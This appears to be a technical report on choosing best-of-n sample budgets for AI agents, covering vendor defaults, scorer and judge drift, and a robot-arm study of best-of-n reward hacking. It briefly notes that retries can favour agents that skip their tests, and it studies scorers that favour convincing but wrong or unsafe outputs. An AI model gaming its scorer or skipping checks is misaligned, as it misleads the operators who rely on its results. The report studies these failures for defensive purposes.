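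OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, limits each run to 10 turns by default. In each turn, the software calls the model and runs any tools the model requests. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run that exceeds the limit ends in an error unless the operator has written a handler that returns a fallback answer. Since version 0.16.0, operators can also remove the limit.

A limit of ten turns is too low for many coding tasks. The coding agent that Zou and colleagues tested took about 39 steps per task, so the limit would have stopped it about a quarter of the way through.

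A turn limit can also select among runs by accident. Suppose the operator's software restarts a task each time a run hits the limit, until one finishes. The operator then uses only runs that finish in time. If a fraction f of the base policy's runs finish in time, the divergence from the base policy is log(1/f), or 1.39 nats when f is a quarter. Retrying this way selects for short runs even though no scorer ranks them, and some may be short because the agent skipped its tests.

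OpenAI's models also have effort settings. OpenAI's *Agents*, the reference for its hosted agent service, lists seven levels from none to max. If the operator doesn't choose one, the service uses the model's default. According to OpenAI's *Models*, the JavaScript version of the Agents SDK instead defaulted in May 2026 to a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, with reasoning effort set to none, to balance quality and latency. OpenAI recommends raising the effort only if the task needs more deliberate reasoning.

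### Settings that run several attempts

Codex Cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding agent, has a true sample budget. OpenAI's *Command line options* (May 2026 version) describes an attempts setting, labelled "best-of-N", that ranges from 1 to 4 and defaults to 1. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N*, dates the feature to June 2025 and explains that each attempt is a complete, independent session on the same prompt.

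With four attempts, the divergence from the base policy is at most 0.64 nats, and a harmful patch is at most four times as likely as under the base policy. Both limits hold whether a program or a person chooses the patch.

Other coding tools offer similar features:

- Coder has a best-of-n mode in its Mux tool for independent attempts at one question, and recommends it for hard debugging, mathematics and code review.
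- Emdash's *Best of N* describes running several different agents, or several copies of one, on the same task. Each works in its own copy of the code.
- Superset's *Race Agents on One Task* gives a recipe with three attempts, after which the user reviews the changes and merges the best.

Superset recommends racing agents on the same task when reviewing three sets of changes takes less work than repeatedly correcting one. So when a person chooses the patch, reading time limits the number of attempts. The reviewer can still prefer a patch that looks finished to one that works, but few people will read 64 patches to find the most convincing one.

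If the attempts come from different agents, there is no single base policy, so the natural comparison is with picking one of the agents at random. With one attempt from each of three agents, no patch can become more than three times as likely as it would be under that random pick.

Claude Code allows larger numbers. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature in which the model writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents (helper agents) in one session and checks their work before the user sees it. Inventive HQ's *Claude Code dynamic workflows*, which covers an early version, gives limits of 16 subagents at once, to protect the user's computer, and 1,000 per run, to stop runaway loops.

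When a hundred subagents each work on a different file, there is no selection. But a script could give several subagents the same job and keep the best result, and then the model chooses the number of attempts, n, when it writes the script. In the extreme case of 1,000 attempts at one decision, the divergence could reach 5.91 nats. The limit on subagents is far too loose to serve as a sample budget, so an operator who needs one would have to write it into the script or turn workflows off. OpenAI's hosted service similarly has a setting that limits how many subagents can run at once, but not how many attempt the same job.

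### What each setting limits

| Setting | What it limits | Default | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude effort | Work per request, loosely | High, or medium on some models | No |
| Claude task budget | Tokens per agent run | Off | No |
| Claude max_tokens | Output tokens per request | The operator sets it | Yes |
| OpenAI reasoning effort | Amount of reasoning | None in the Agents SDK | No fixed token limit |
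| Agents SDK turn limit | Turns per run | 10 | Yes, unless removed |
| Codex Cloud attempts | Complete attempts per task | 1, with a maximum of 4 | Yes |
| Claude Code workflow limits | Subagents | 16 at once, 1,000 per run | Yes |

None of these settings limits money directly, although operators often worry about cost. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports complaints from business customers that Claude Fable 5 used so many tokens that it exhausted their budgets or ran up large bills. Bernstein, a small open-source tool, does set a dollar limit. According to its *Task budgets countdown*, the tool gives the agent a running count of its remaining tokens, dollars and steps, and kills runs that go over budget.

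None of the default settings directly limits divergence from the base policy, although the number of attempts implies a maximum. An operator who wants to draw 64 candidates but stay within 1 nat of the base policy has to build the selection step in separate software, using a method such as soft best-of-n.

A provider could also generate several candidates within a single request and return only the best. Hallie's explanation of effort, which is meant for users and is not a commitment, describes one stream of tokens with no selection among alternatives. OpenAI's reference defines effort only as the amount of reasoning, which neither confirms nor rules out such selection.

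Any hidden sampling by the provider would multiply the effect of the operator's own sampling. If the provider keeps one of four candidates and the operator then keeps one of four results, an outcome can become up to 16 times as likely as under a single raw draw. An operator who measures through the same service is partly protected, because the labelled pool and the estimate of p already include the provider's selection, and the operator's own sampling adds a factor of at most four. The greater risk is that the provider starts or stops the hidden sampling later, which would change the base policy without changing any visible setting.

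### How vendors choose the default

Hallie describes the default effort as the level at which the model does as much work on a task as most people would want, and recommends it for most work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company sets effort levels by choosing points on the curve of output quality against compute, then makes one of them the default in each product.

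This is a sensible way to set a compute budget for an average user. But a default effort level is no guide to how many candidates the agent should draw, because the vendor doesn't know which scorer an operator uses or how serious a mistake would be.

A default of one attempt is safe with any scorer, because the scorer has nothing to choose from. But when the scorer is good, a single attempt gives lower quality than selecting among several. For example, Raghavendra and colleagues' bug-fixing agent gained nine points from selection.

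Vendors also have financial reasons to prefer one default over another. A vendor that charges per token earns more from a higher default, while a vendor that charges a flat subscription saves compute with a lower one. This gives operators a reason to check the default on their own tasks, though it doesn't show that a vendor chose any particular default for financial reasons.

### Claude Code's default in spring 2026

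In February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with high effort as the default. For some users, the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium and explained the change in a message in the product. In its internal tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly reduced delay on most tasks. Medium effort also helped users stay within their usage limits.

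Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see with a startup notice and an on-screen selector, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic restored the high default because users had said they would rather start there and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

This episode suggests that people tend to keep a default even when many complain about the results. The evidence is weak because Anthropic gives no percentage, and the users who complained may not be the ones who kept medium. Some of those who kept it may have tried both levels and preferred the faster one. A better test would randomly assign new users different defaults and compare the levels they end up using.

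The complaints are also hard to attribute to effort alone. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and fixed it on April 10. For the last 12 days of the medium default, users could have been noticing either problem.

Defaults may have a stronger effect on deployed agents, because often nobody is watching an automated run. A person using Claude Code can see a notice at startup, but if an organisation's cap lowers a background agent's requested effort level, the warning appears only in a debug log.

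Internal tests can easily miss a loss, as a third change from the same period shows. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction for the model to keep its messages short, after testing it for several weeks and finding no problem. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example of a two-point gain, detecting a drop of three percentage points takes about 860 tasks.

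Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations, longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that could reduce intelligence. Medium effort later became the default again with Opus 5.5, this time on better evidence. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work.

### When a default changes under a running agent

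An operator who leaves a setting blank gets whatever the vendor currently recommends. A request with no effort level runs at high on Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5. Effort levels with the same name aren't comparable between models, because Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each one. Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, so copying a setting from Opus 5 would not reproduce its behaviour.

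OpenAI has changed the Agents SDK's defaults more than once. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, version 0.7.0 changed the default reasoning effort for gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.2 from low to none, and operators who relied on low had to set it themselves. Version 0.16.0 changed the default model from gpt-4.1 to gpt-5.4-mini. In either case, an operator could have changed the agent's base policy just by updating the SDK.

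The same model can also have different defaults in different products. Opus 4.7 defaults to high effort through the API, but Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives its default in Claude Code as xhigh. Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high through the API and medium in Claude Code. An operator who builds a labelled pool through the API and then deploys the agent in Claude Code, without setting effort in either, has measured a different base policy from the one deployed.

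A Claude Code session takes its level from the first of these that is set: an environment variable, a choice made during the session, an option at launch, a saved setting, or the model's default. The operator therefore needs to record the level each run used, not just the one in a configuration file.

Model names can cause the same problem. In Claude Code, the short name "opus" refers to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's API but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, and it switches to newer models over time. An operator can prevent this by specifying the full model name.

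Even then, one candidate in a set of four might come from a different model than the others. If a safety filter flags a request to Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity risk, Claude Code can rerun it on Opus 4.8 and continue the session there. The session keeps its effort level, so it stays at medium even though Opus 4.8 defaults to high.

Anthropic's *Set a default model for your organization* says that administrators can either follow the company's recommended effort level, which updates automatically, or fix a level. Following the recommendation is convenient for staff using a chat product, but a fixed model and effort level are safer for an agent with a measured sample budget, because the operator can then measure again before switching.

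### Designs for a sample-budget default

The simplest design is a low default that anyone can raise. It protects operators who never look at the setting, and it lets those with a good scorer use a larger budget without asking permission. The Agents SDK limits turns this way, with a default of 10 and an option to remove the limit.

Its weakness is that operators are likely to raise the limit when results disappoint them. If the cause is a bad scorer, more candidates can make the results worse. In the earlier example where quality collapses in the top 5% of scores, an operator who doubled from four samples to eight would lose all the gain from selection.

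A *hard ceiling* prevents this. Codex Cloud lets users request at most four attempts, which is still harmless in the example but not with every scorer. For three of the bad pairings that Gui and colleagues found on Python problems, quality fell from the second sample on.

Anthropic's *Manage model access for your organization* describes effort ceilings that an administrator can set for each model. Members of the organisation see only the levels they are allowed to use. Each ceiling starts at the model's highest level, so it has no effect until an administrator lowers it. If someone has several roles with different ceilings, the highest applies, up to the organisation's own limit.

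An enforced ceiling suits sample budgets well because the np bound on harm holds only if every run respects the cap. A single exempt run with 1,000 candidates would invalidate the bound. The rule for combining roles would also need to be reversed, so that the lowest applicable cap applies. However, a ceiling can block a safe use of many candidates, as in the earlier example of a strict check with independent errors.

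The third option is to require a new measurement before each increase. The operator's software would store the cap with the model version, effort level, scorer and labelled results that support it. To raise the cap, someone would have to supply results at the higher n. If the model or scorer changed, the cap would return to one until someone measured again.

None of the settings in the table works this way, though some include parts of the design. Anthropic advises operators to test several effort levels on their own tasks for each new model instead of carrying over an old setting, but nothing enforces this. Claude Code saves effort levels separately for each model, so choosing high for one doesn't set it for the next. It also normally applies the max level only to the current session, so that increase expires on its own.

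The main objection is cost, because detecting a two-point gain from doubling the number of samples can take about 2,000 labelled tasks, which many small operators can't afford. Most of them might not need that test, since 59 of the 65 pairings that Gui and colleagues tested showed no warning sign up to 32 samples. A cheaper requirement would be evidence that the higher cap does no serious harm, such as 300 test tasks without a harmful result.

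For agents whose mistakes are easy to undo, a reasonable policy would be to default to one attempt, let operators choose up to about four freely, and require a labelled pool for anything higher. For actions that can't be undone, even raising the budget from one to two should require an estimate of the harm rate. The threshold of four is a judgment based on the curves in the earlier examples. Operators whose scorer is known to be poor should keep the default of one.

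## What happens to a tuned budget when the tasks or the scorer change?

An operator tunes a budget for one mix of tasks, one base model, one scorer and one environment, meaning the systems or physical surroundings the agent acts on. Any of the four can change after deployment. Customers may bring new kinds of work, vendors may release new models and judges, or a database may lose its backup. Whether the old budget still works depends on the terms in which the operator set it.

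### The terms that each change alters

If an agent's tasks fall into groups, its quality curve is

V(n) = Σ w_g ∫₀¹ Q_g(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where w_g is the share of tasks in group g, and Q_g(u) is the average quality of that group's candidates at score percentile u.

- A different mix of tasks alters the shares w_g. A new kind of task adds a group whose Q_g nobody has measured.
- A new base model writes different candidates, so those at a given percentile may be better or worse than before.
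- A new scorer puts the same candidates in a different order.
- A change in the environment alters the quality of the candidates themselves. A patch that works with one version of a library may fail with the next, even though its score is the same.

None of these changes affects the density n uⁿ⁻¹, so log n − (n − 1)/n is still an upper bound on the divergence. But they can change the divergence at which quality peaks.

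A modest change in the mix of tasks can reverse which budget is better. In the earlier example, easy tasks do best with three samples and hard tasks keep improving with more. When the two kinds are equally common, 200 samples give higher average quality than three (0.433 against 0.329). If easy tasks grow to 60% of the total, three samples do better (0.389 against 0.346), even though the agent does each kind of task as well as before. To work this out from the new shares, an operator needs a separate curve for each kind of task, not just the average.

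A budget that has become too large tends to lose more of the available gain than one that has become too small. In Gao and colleagues' formula, R = d(α − βd), a larger β means more damage from selection. If β doubles and an operator keeps the budget that used to maximize R, the whole gain from selection disappears, although the new best budget would give half of the old gain. If β halves instead, the old budget gives three quarters of the gain available at the new peak. These fractions are the same for any α and β.

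### New tasks

A reward model's accuracy can fall almost to chance outside the domain of its training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports how often reward models prefer the better of two answers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In its RewardMATH results, an explicit reward model, which is trained to output a rating, was right 97.9% of the time on familiar data, 91.8% after changes in wording and 56.3% in a different domain. An implicit reward model, which uses a language model's own probabilities as the score, was right 51.5% of the time after the changes in wording.

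The six bad pairings that Gui and colleagues found on Python problems all had rank accuracies below 54%, when guessing would give 50%, and their best budgets were one or two samples. An operator who moves a scorer to a new domain could therefore see the best budget fall from dozens of samples to one or two, with little gain from selection.

A scorer can be less accurate on new questions, even of a familiar kind. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language-model judges on competition mathematics and on exam questions. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on unseen questions from the same dataset than on new answers to questions from their training set. An operator who checks a scorer on questions from its training set will overrate it and probably set the budget too high.

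Harder tasks mainly make a verifier reject more correct answers, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues found in *Variation in Verification* (2025). They had 15 language models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. The share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, and their own solutions are more often wrong on hard problems. Errors in the verifier's own solution appeared in 39.1% of the rejections of correct answers on the hard problems.

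This lowers the success rate at which extra samples stop helping. In the earlier example of an agent that keeps sampling until a program passes its tests, success levelled off at 75% when the tests accepted 90% of correct programs. If they accepted only half of the correct programs and as many wrong ones as before, success would level off at 62.5%, even if the agent wrote correct programs just as often.

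A new task can also contain a false premise, which a model can build into both the program and the tests. *Verification Trap* attributes selection failures to this shared assumption. In these failures, a correct program may already be among the candidates but lose to one that fits the premise. Outside evidence, such as robustness checks that don't rely on the premise, could recover some of the correct programs. Because of this risk, a labelled pool of carefully written bug reports is a poor guide to how many samples to use on careless ones.

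### A new base model

Upgrading the model that writes the candidates can make the scorer less useful. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a verifier based on Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong answers looked sound, while weak models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves.

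This makes selection much less useful for the stronger model. The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the share of correct answers it accepts, divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer, this factor would be 1/0.32, or 3.1, for the weaker model and 1/0.83, or 1.2, for the stronger one. Suppose the weaker model is right 40% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Choosing among accepted answers could raise the weaker model's accuracy to 68%, but the stronger model's only to 83%. An operator who kept the same sample budget after the upgrade would be paying for extra samples that add at most three points.

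Trained judges have the same problem with newer models. Singh and colleagues trained nine judges on mathematics answers from older, weaker models, and all nine were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved every judge, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated training data was part of the cause. The retrained judges did about as well as the old ones on the older models' answers. Some of the original drop in accuracy could also be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, whatever the judge's training.

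Not every change in the base policy has this effect. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge while reinforcement learning changed the small model it was scoring, Qwen3-1.7B. Across 25,600 answers per run, the judge's average score never rose above the model's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. This is encouraging for gradual changes, but an accurate average doesn't guarantee that the highest scores go to correct answers. The earlier results on different base policies were mixed. Gao and colleagues' peak barely moved between two sizes of policy, but each of the bad Python pairings looked good with some policies and bad with others.

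Together, these results give no safe rule for reusing a budget with a new model. A small update may leave the peak where it was, but a replacement from another family, or one that solves far more of the tasks, requires a new measurement.

### A different input to the same scorer

Software can change a scorer's behaviour without changing the model behind it. Gui and colleagues tested this with a fixed set of mathematics answers, 256 to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, all written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept the answers and the reward models the same and changed only the text that the reward models received:

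- *Question and answer* is the normal format, with the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's reply.
- *Answer only* leaves out the question and presents the answer as the user's message.
- *Masked question* keeps the normal format but replaces the question with "[Question omitted]".
- *Shuffled question* keeps the normal format but pairs each answer with a question from a different problem.

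| Reward model | Input | Rank accuracy | Top 1% of scores: share correct minus average | Peak n | Loss from peak to n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Answer only | 0.581 | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Masked question | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Shuffled question | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |
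| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Question and answer | 0.812 | +0.084 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 0.799 | +0.101 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Masked question | 0.792 | +0.089 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Shuffled question | 0.639 | +0.005 | 8 | 0.023 |

For the Tulu model, leaving out the question moved the peak in accuracy from 64 samples to 4. Accuracy then fell by 6 points between 4 and 256 samples (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8), the only loss in the table that is clearly different from zero.

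Hiding the question from the reward model doesn't seem enough to explain the failure. The masked version hides it too, and there the peak was at 96 samples with no clear loss. The main remaining difference is that the answer-only format presents the answer as something the user said, which Gui and colleagues call an important confound. They didn't test a version that keeps the question and changes only who appears to be speaking, so the experiment can't establish that the format alone caused the failure.

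The failure was also specific to one model. The Skywork model in the table ranked answers almost as well without the question as with it, and its quality was still rising at 256 samples. On GSM8K, the easier set of school problems, none of the four reward models had a clear fall in quality in either format tested, with or without the question.

A developer who tidies up the code that builds the scorer's prompt could change the scorer without realizing it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends treating prompts, scoring rubrics, thresholds and normalization as part of the reward function, and versioning them with the reward model.

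### A new version of the scorer

Operators who use a language model as the scorer often switch to the next version when it comes out. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, and measured how much the top-scoring 30% changed between versions. They also had each version score the proposals twice to measure how much the selection changes by chance.

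| Update | Share of the top 30% that changed | Amount expected from rescoring with the same version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | about 25% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | about 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | about 45% |

Most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral would have happened anyway, because these judges give different scores when they are rerun on the same proposal. But Gemma's new version did rank the proposals differently.

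Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways in which an update to the judge can change scores. If the new version is only more generous or more severe, every score moves but the order stays the same, so best-of-n picks the same candidates. If the order changes, the quality curve changes too, and the old peak no longer applies. If the judge stops distinguishing between candidates, selection has almost no effect.

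Mistral Small 3.2 is an example of the last of these. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and if that rate held among candidates for a single task, four candidates would all tie about 75% of the time. The model still wrote a different, specific assessment of each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, so only the final score had become uninformative. Rewording the prompt partly fixed this, and the same model didn't have this problem when scoring code reviews, so a good result in one domain or with one prompt doesn't carry over to another.

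An update can also make a scorer better. The new Qwen and Gemma versions separated sound proposals from flawed ones more clearly than the old ones. Quality may then peak at a larger budget, in which case an operator who keeps the old budget loses some quality. But newer versions aren't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain between adjacent releases of the MiniMax models. Among the Qwen3 sizes it compared, the only robust gain was from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether realistic disturbances to conversations affect reward models. One Skywork model showed statistically detectable effects for six of ten kinds of disturbance, and its V2 successor showed them for all ten, though a detectable effect may still be small.

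Changes in severity are common and can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of judge versions on student essays and found that all five differed in severity, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. In four pairs, agreement with human graders also changed, so a change in severity may be a sign that the scorer ranks outputs differently too. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable on the platform partway through the study, and an operator who depends on a hosted scorer could also be forced to switch.

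*Poolwise* (2026) points out that shifting all of a task's candidate scores by the same amount can't change which candidate wins, but does change which ones pass a fixed threshold. The earlier agent stops at the first score of at least 0.9 and draws ten candidates on average. If a new version of the scorer lowers every score by 0.05, the average doubles to 20. If it lowers every score by 0.1, no candidate passes, and the agent keeps drawing until it reaches its cap. Such a shift doesn't affect soft best-of-n either, because adding a constant to every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Changing the spread of the scores does affect it, in the same way as changing λ.

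### A simulator that doesn't match the robot

A budget can become wrong even if the tasks, model and scorer stay the same. In the earlier example of deleted records, the best cap was three samples if a backup worked 99% of the time and one sample if there was no backup. If someone cancels the backup service, a cap of three becomes too high, but the scores don't change. Moving an agent from a test database to a live one can also make a harmless command harmful.

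The closest controlled evidence on this kind of mismatch comes from robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a physics simulator as the scorer for a robot arm, which was itself simulated along with its surroundings. The study introduced deliberate errors into the scorer's simulator and left the arm and its surroundings unchanged. A similar mismatch would arise if the scorer's simulator stayed the same and the arm wore out, although wear would also change how well the base policy performs by itself.

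The base policy, a model called π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. At each decision it proposed between 1 and 75 short movement sequences. The scorer simulated each one for five control steps and gave equal weight to safety and to progress on the task. The arm carried out the top-scoring sequence, then the process repeated, up to 40 times per episode. The 60 test cases included placing objects, avoiding obstacles and handing things to a simulated person. Each case had ten episodes at each setting.

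One error added about 10 cm of noise to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the arm in the scorer's simulator respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

| Scorer | n | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| No errors | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
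| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Average of the three errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selection with a faulty scorer was still slightly better than no selection. The scorer's errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and about four fifths of the reduction in violations. An operator who tracked only completed tasks would therefore have missed most of the damage.

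The agent did much worse on some groups of tasks when it had more candidates. On the hardest tasks involving a simulated person, with an arm that responds too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, so the 12-point fall has a standard error of more than 8 points. Khattar and colleagues also picked out this group after seeing the results. With 18 episodes per case instead of 10, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, which makes the fall more credible. A similar fall on the easiest obstacle tasks shrank with the additional episodes.

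In both of these groups, the average predicted score also fell when the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. The clearest overoptimization occurred instead on the easiest obstacle tasks with noisy positions. There, this increase in candidates raised the predicted score from 0.182 to 0.202, but the same actions' score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completions fell from 16 of 50 episodes to 10.

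Khattar and colleagues then looked at individual unsafe actions. Sometimes the scorer predicted a violation but still selected the action because it made enough progress on the task. This can happen even with a perfect simulator, and an operator can prevent it by giving safety more weight. In other cases, which they call *missed unsafe choices*, the scorer predicted no violation but the action caused one. These increased as n grew, from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

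In a replay of saved decisions with noisy positions, a stricter rule considered only actions predicted to be safe. Missed unsafe choices still rose, from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Some of this increase may arise because the count excludes decisions where no candidate looked safe, and there were 268 of those with five candidates. But even a strict filter based on the scorer's predictions can't catch an action that the scorer wrongly predicts is safe.

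### Settings tuned for one kind of error

The same experiment tested whether tuning can repair the damage. With 75 candidates, soft best-of-n raised safe completion by about four points for both errors in the arm's response, and by about one point for noisy positions. The best selection strength was different for each error, so an operator who doesn't know how the scorer is wrong can't pick the right strength in advance.

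Khattar and colleagues also used the SLOP method of Wang and colleagues to fit new weights for safety and progress, separately for each error. For the errors in the arm's response, they fitted the weights on three cases and tested them on the other 57. The results at n = 75, compared with soft selection using the original weights, were mixed:

- When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% and violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4%. Most of the benefit appeared in some groups. On the hardest tasks involving a simulated person, 43 of 50 episodes ended in safe completion, up from 34.
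- When it responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%.
- With noisy positions, safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. The fitted weight for safety was zero. These weights had the advantage of being fitted on the same 60 cases that tested them.

The weights were fitted on only three cases, so a larger set might have worked better. The fitted weights also changed how hard the agent selected. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, selection became three to four times softer, which could explain part of the loss. Even so, a setting that clearly helps one group can do harm elsewhere, and the operator needs labelled results from the new conditions to tell whether it does.

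### What each procedure withstands

The table compares the procedures for setting a budget by what an operator has to do after each change.

| Procedure | New tasks | New base model | New scorer | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured peak, in samples or nats | Measure again | Measure again | Measure again | Measure again |
| Data-size rule | No guidance | No guidance | Adjust for the amount of training data | No guidance |
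| Stopping rule that learns its threshold | Threshold adapts, cap doesn't | Threshold adapts, cap doesn't | Threshold adapts, cap doesn't | No response |
| np bound on harm | Estimate p again | Estimate p again | Still valid | Estimate p again |
| Cap certified with test runs | Test again | Test again | Test again | Test again |
| Product default | No guidance | No guidance | No guidance | No guidance |

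The measured peak uses the most information about the agent, so it depends on all four conditions. Limits based on the scorer's typical error or its correlation with quality also depend on all four, because both quantities are averages over particular candidates and tasks. These limits are more cautious than a measured peak and may still hold by luck after a small change, but their guarantees no longer apply.

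The np bound holds for any scorer, but it increases with the base policy's harm rate. In the earlier example, a rate of one in 10,000 allowed ten samples. If new tasks raise the rate to one in 2,000, ten samples could cause harm on up to one task in 200, and the largest safe budget falls to two samples.

For an agent that selects at every step, the bound holds after a change of scorer only if p is an upper limit for every situation the agent could reach. A value of p measured on ordinary runs isn't enough, because a new scorer can steer the agent into situations it rarely reached before, where its ordinary actions may be more dangerous. An upper limit for every reachable situation is much harder to establish. An agent that chooses among whole runs doesn't have this problem, because every candidate comes from the unselected base policy.

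A stopping rule such as Kalayci and colleagues' estimates the distribution of scores separately for each task, so it can adjust to a stricter scorer or a new kind of question without anyone resetting the threshold. But it still can't detect a bad scorer, and after the scorer changes, the only protection against a bad one is a cap that was measured with the old scorer.

The data-size rule depends on a scorer's training set but not, in practice, on the agent's task. It would therefore give the explicit reward model the same budget on familiar data, where the model was right 97.9% of the time, as in the new domain, where it was right 56.3% of the time. The rule also doesn't cover replacing a reward model with unit tests, which have no preference data.

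A default budget is the hardest kind to judge after a change, because it usually comes with no record of the tasks, model or scorer it was based on. An operator who measured a peak knows which conditions to compare with the current ones. A default of one attempt is safe with any scorer, but a new model or environment can make that attempt more likely to cause harm.

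## How can an operator notice that a budget is out of date and reset it?

Some of the changes that put a budget out of date are announced, such as a new model version, and others can only be found by checking the agent's live work. A maintenance routine that covers both could go like this:

1. Store each cap with the conditions it was measured under.
2. When one of those conditions changes, measure again before relying on the cap.
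3. Between changes, grade a random sample of live decisions with the trusted measure.
4. On a small share of reversible tasks, compare quality at the cap with quality at n = 1.
5. Run a statistical test on the grades that can raise an alarm on any day.
6. After an alarm, switch to a fallback budget and reset the cap using fresh tasks.

The parts come from research on monitoring deployed models. There seem to be no published tests of the whole routine on sample budgets.

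### What to store with each cap

The record should include the full model name, effort level, prompts, tools, scorer version, scorer prompt, task mix, source of the quality labels and largest n in the pool. It should also include technical settings such as sampling temperature and numerical precision. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets and found that changing only one of these two settings could invalidate an error guarantee, even on the same tasks. Anthropic says some Claude models let software change the effort level during a conversation, so one run can use several levels.

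The operator's software can compare this record with the current configuration before every run. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, prompts, document search or documents change substantially.

An operator needs to test whether a new model will follow the old rules, because asking it isn't enough. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) ran 5,760 compliance tests in 12 regulated fields on three models with the same instructions and memory. All three models reported full compliance with the policy, but their decisions under pressure differed.

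A model can also change while its version name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day, but the function it wrote the next day failed one. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the vendor's infrastructure was the cause, but a single failure could also be ordinary randomness in the model's output.

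### What a new measurement can reuse

Measuring again doesn't always mean building a new labelled pool.

| What changed | What the operator can keep | What the operator has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Candidates and quality labels | Scores |
| Task mix, with the same kinds of task | Everything | The average, using the new shares |
| New kind of task | The pool for the old kinds | Candidates, scores and labels for the new kind |
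| Environment | Candidates, if the change wouldn't have altered the runs | Labels, and scores if the scorer uses the environment |
| Base model or effort level | The tasks | Candidates, scores and labels |

Resetting the budget takes the least work when the scorer changes, because whether a patch is correct doesn't depend on the scorer. With 500 tasks and 16 patches each, the operator rescores the 8,000 patches and recomputes the curve without any new labels.

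A short audit can show whether even that is necessary. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 scoring calls on a fixed set of examples to check for the three kinds of change described earlier. They recommend withholding a scorer that gives nearly everything the same score, and rescoring if the ranking has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version. If the scores have only moved up or down, recalibration is enough, and plain best-of-n doesn't need it.

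To check a sample budget, the audit would need several candidates for each task. Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing part of their data, but the same thresholds later gave the right diagnosis for two other pairs of scorers.

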